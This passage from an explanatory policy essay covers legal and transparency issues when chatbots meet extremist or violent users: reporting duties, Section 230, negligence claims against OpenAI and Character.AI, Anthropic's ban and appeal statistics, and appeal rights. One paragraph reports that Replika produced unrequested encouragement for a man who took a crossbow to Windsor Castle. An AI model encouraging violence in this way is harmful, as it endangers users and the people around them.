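American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, but federal law contains no general duty to report users who threaten violence. A 2015 Senate bill would have required technology companies to report terrorist activity they knew about, but Congress never passed it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. But it defines catastrophes by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a school shooting would usually fall well below that.

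The Stored Communications Act generally bars email and messaging services from giving the government the contents of users' messages without legal process, but has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, which is narrower than ruling that it never applies. If other courts went further and ruled that the Act does not cover chatbots, Americans' conversations with chatbots would lose this protection, and users would depend more on the companies' own policies.

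The families allege negligence, so the courts may have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. OpenAI argues that none of the messages mentioned the school or the plaintiffs. This resembles a long-running dispute about *Tarasoff*, over how clearly a patient must identify a victim before the therapist has to act. The plaintiffs can reply that a company that banned someone over violent activity could foresee harm to somebody, even if it could not identify the victim.

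### Who is legally the speaker

A person who posts propaganda on a forum is the speaker, and American law generally protects the forum. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot's answer has at least three possible sources: the user who asked for it, the developer who built the app and wrote its standing instructions, and the company that trained the model.

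The case for treating the user as the speaker is strongest when the user asks for a speech and then posts it. It is weak when the chatbot produces encouragement the user did not ask for, as Replika did with the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. A developer who instructs a bot to behave like an extremist recruiter clearly shares responsibility, but one who builds a homework app has done nothing comparable.

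Model providers have a weak claim to protection under Section 230, because it does not cover anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and the provider trained the model that writes the text. A provider could argue that its model is a neutral tool that follows the user's request, but this is more persuasive for a translation than for a newly written speech. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it lapsed.

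Losing that protection would not automatically make a provider liable. Most extremist speech is legal in the United States, and a provider could argue that the First Amendment protects its model's output or the user's right to read it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to accept that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The judge also let the plaintiff, whose teenage son had killed himself, sue over the app as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court never reviewed the decision. Product liability law is useful to plaintiffs because they must prove only that the company designed the product badly and that this caused harm, not that anyone was speaking.

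### What companies disclose

GIFCT expects its members to publish regular transparency reports. The large social media companies give separate figures for extremism. Meta, for example, reports how much terrorist content it acts on, how much of that it found before users reported it, and how much it restores.

AI providers publish much less. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans and appeals but no breakdown by reason, so a ban for requesting ISIS propaganda can't be distinguished from one for using Claude from an unsupported country. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the same kinds of totals for the previous six months.

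| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the success rate for appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed in either period, so the number of overturned bans is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong.

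In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, 84 percent of them because an upload matched a known hash. Anthropic gives no figure for police referrals over violence. OpenAI's April statement has no figures for bans, appeals or referrals. A yearly count of OpenAI's police referrals, and of how many the police found useful, would show more about how its threshold works than the published wording does, without helping anyone evade detection.

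The DSA has produced only partial disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The overview does not list them, but it refers to blocking links through a search provider, which suggests that web search is one. The report may not cover ordinary conversations, where most extremist requests would occur.

### Appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal to the company. Users banned from Facebook can appeal to Meta and may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board. In the EU, the DSA gives users of online platforms the right to complain to the platform and to take the dispute to an independent body. Those rights do not extend to search engines, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself give them to banned ChatGPT users.

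For an appeal against a ban to be useful, the provider would need to tell the user which rule they are accused of breaking and roughly which conversations were at issue. Otherwise, a doctoral student with hundreds of chats about ISIS would not know which one to explain. Providers may worry that such detail would help extremists avoid detection, but they could identify the conversation without revealing what triggered the flag. They could also have someone who knows the subject read the student's reply.

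Users cannot appeal a police referral before the company makes it, because the company cannot safely warn someone it believes is planning an attack. An innocent person may therefore first learn of the report when police arrive at their door.
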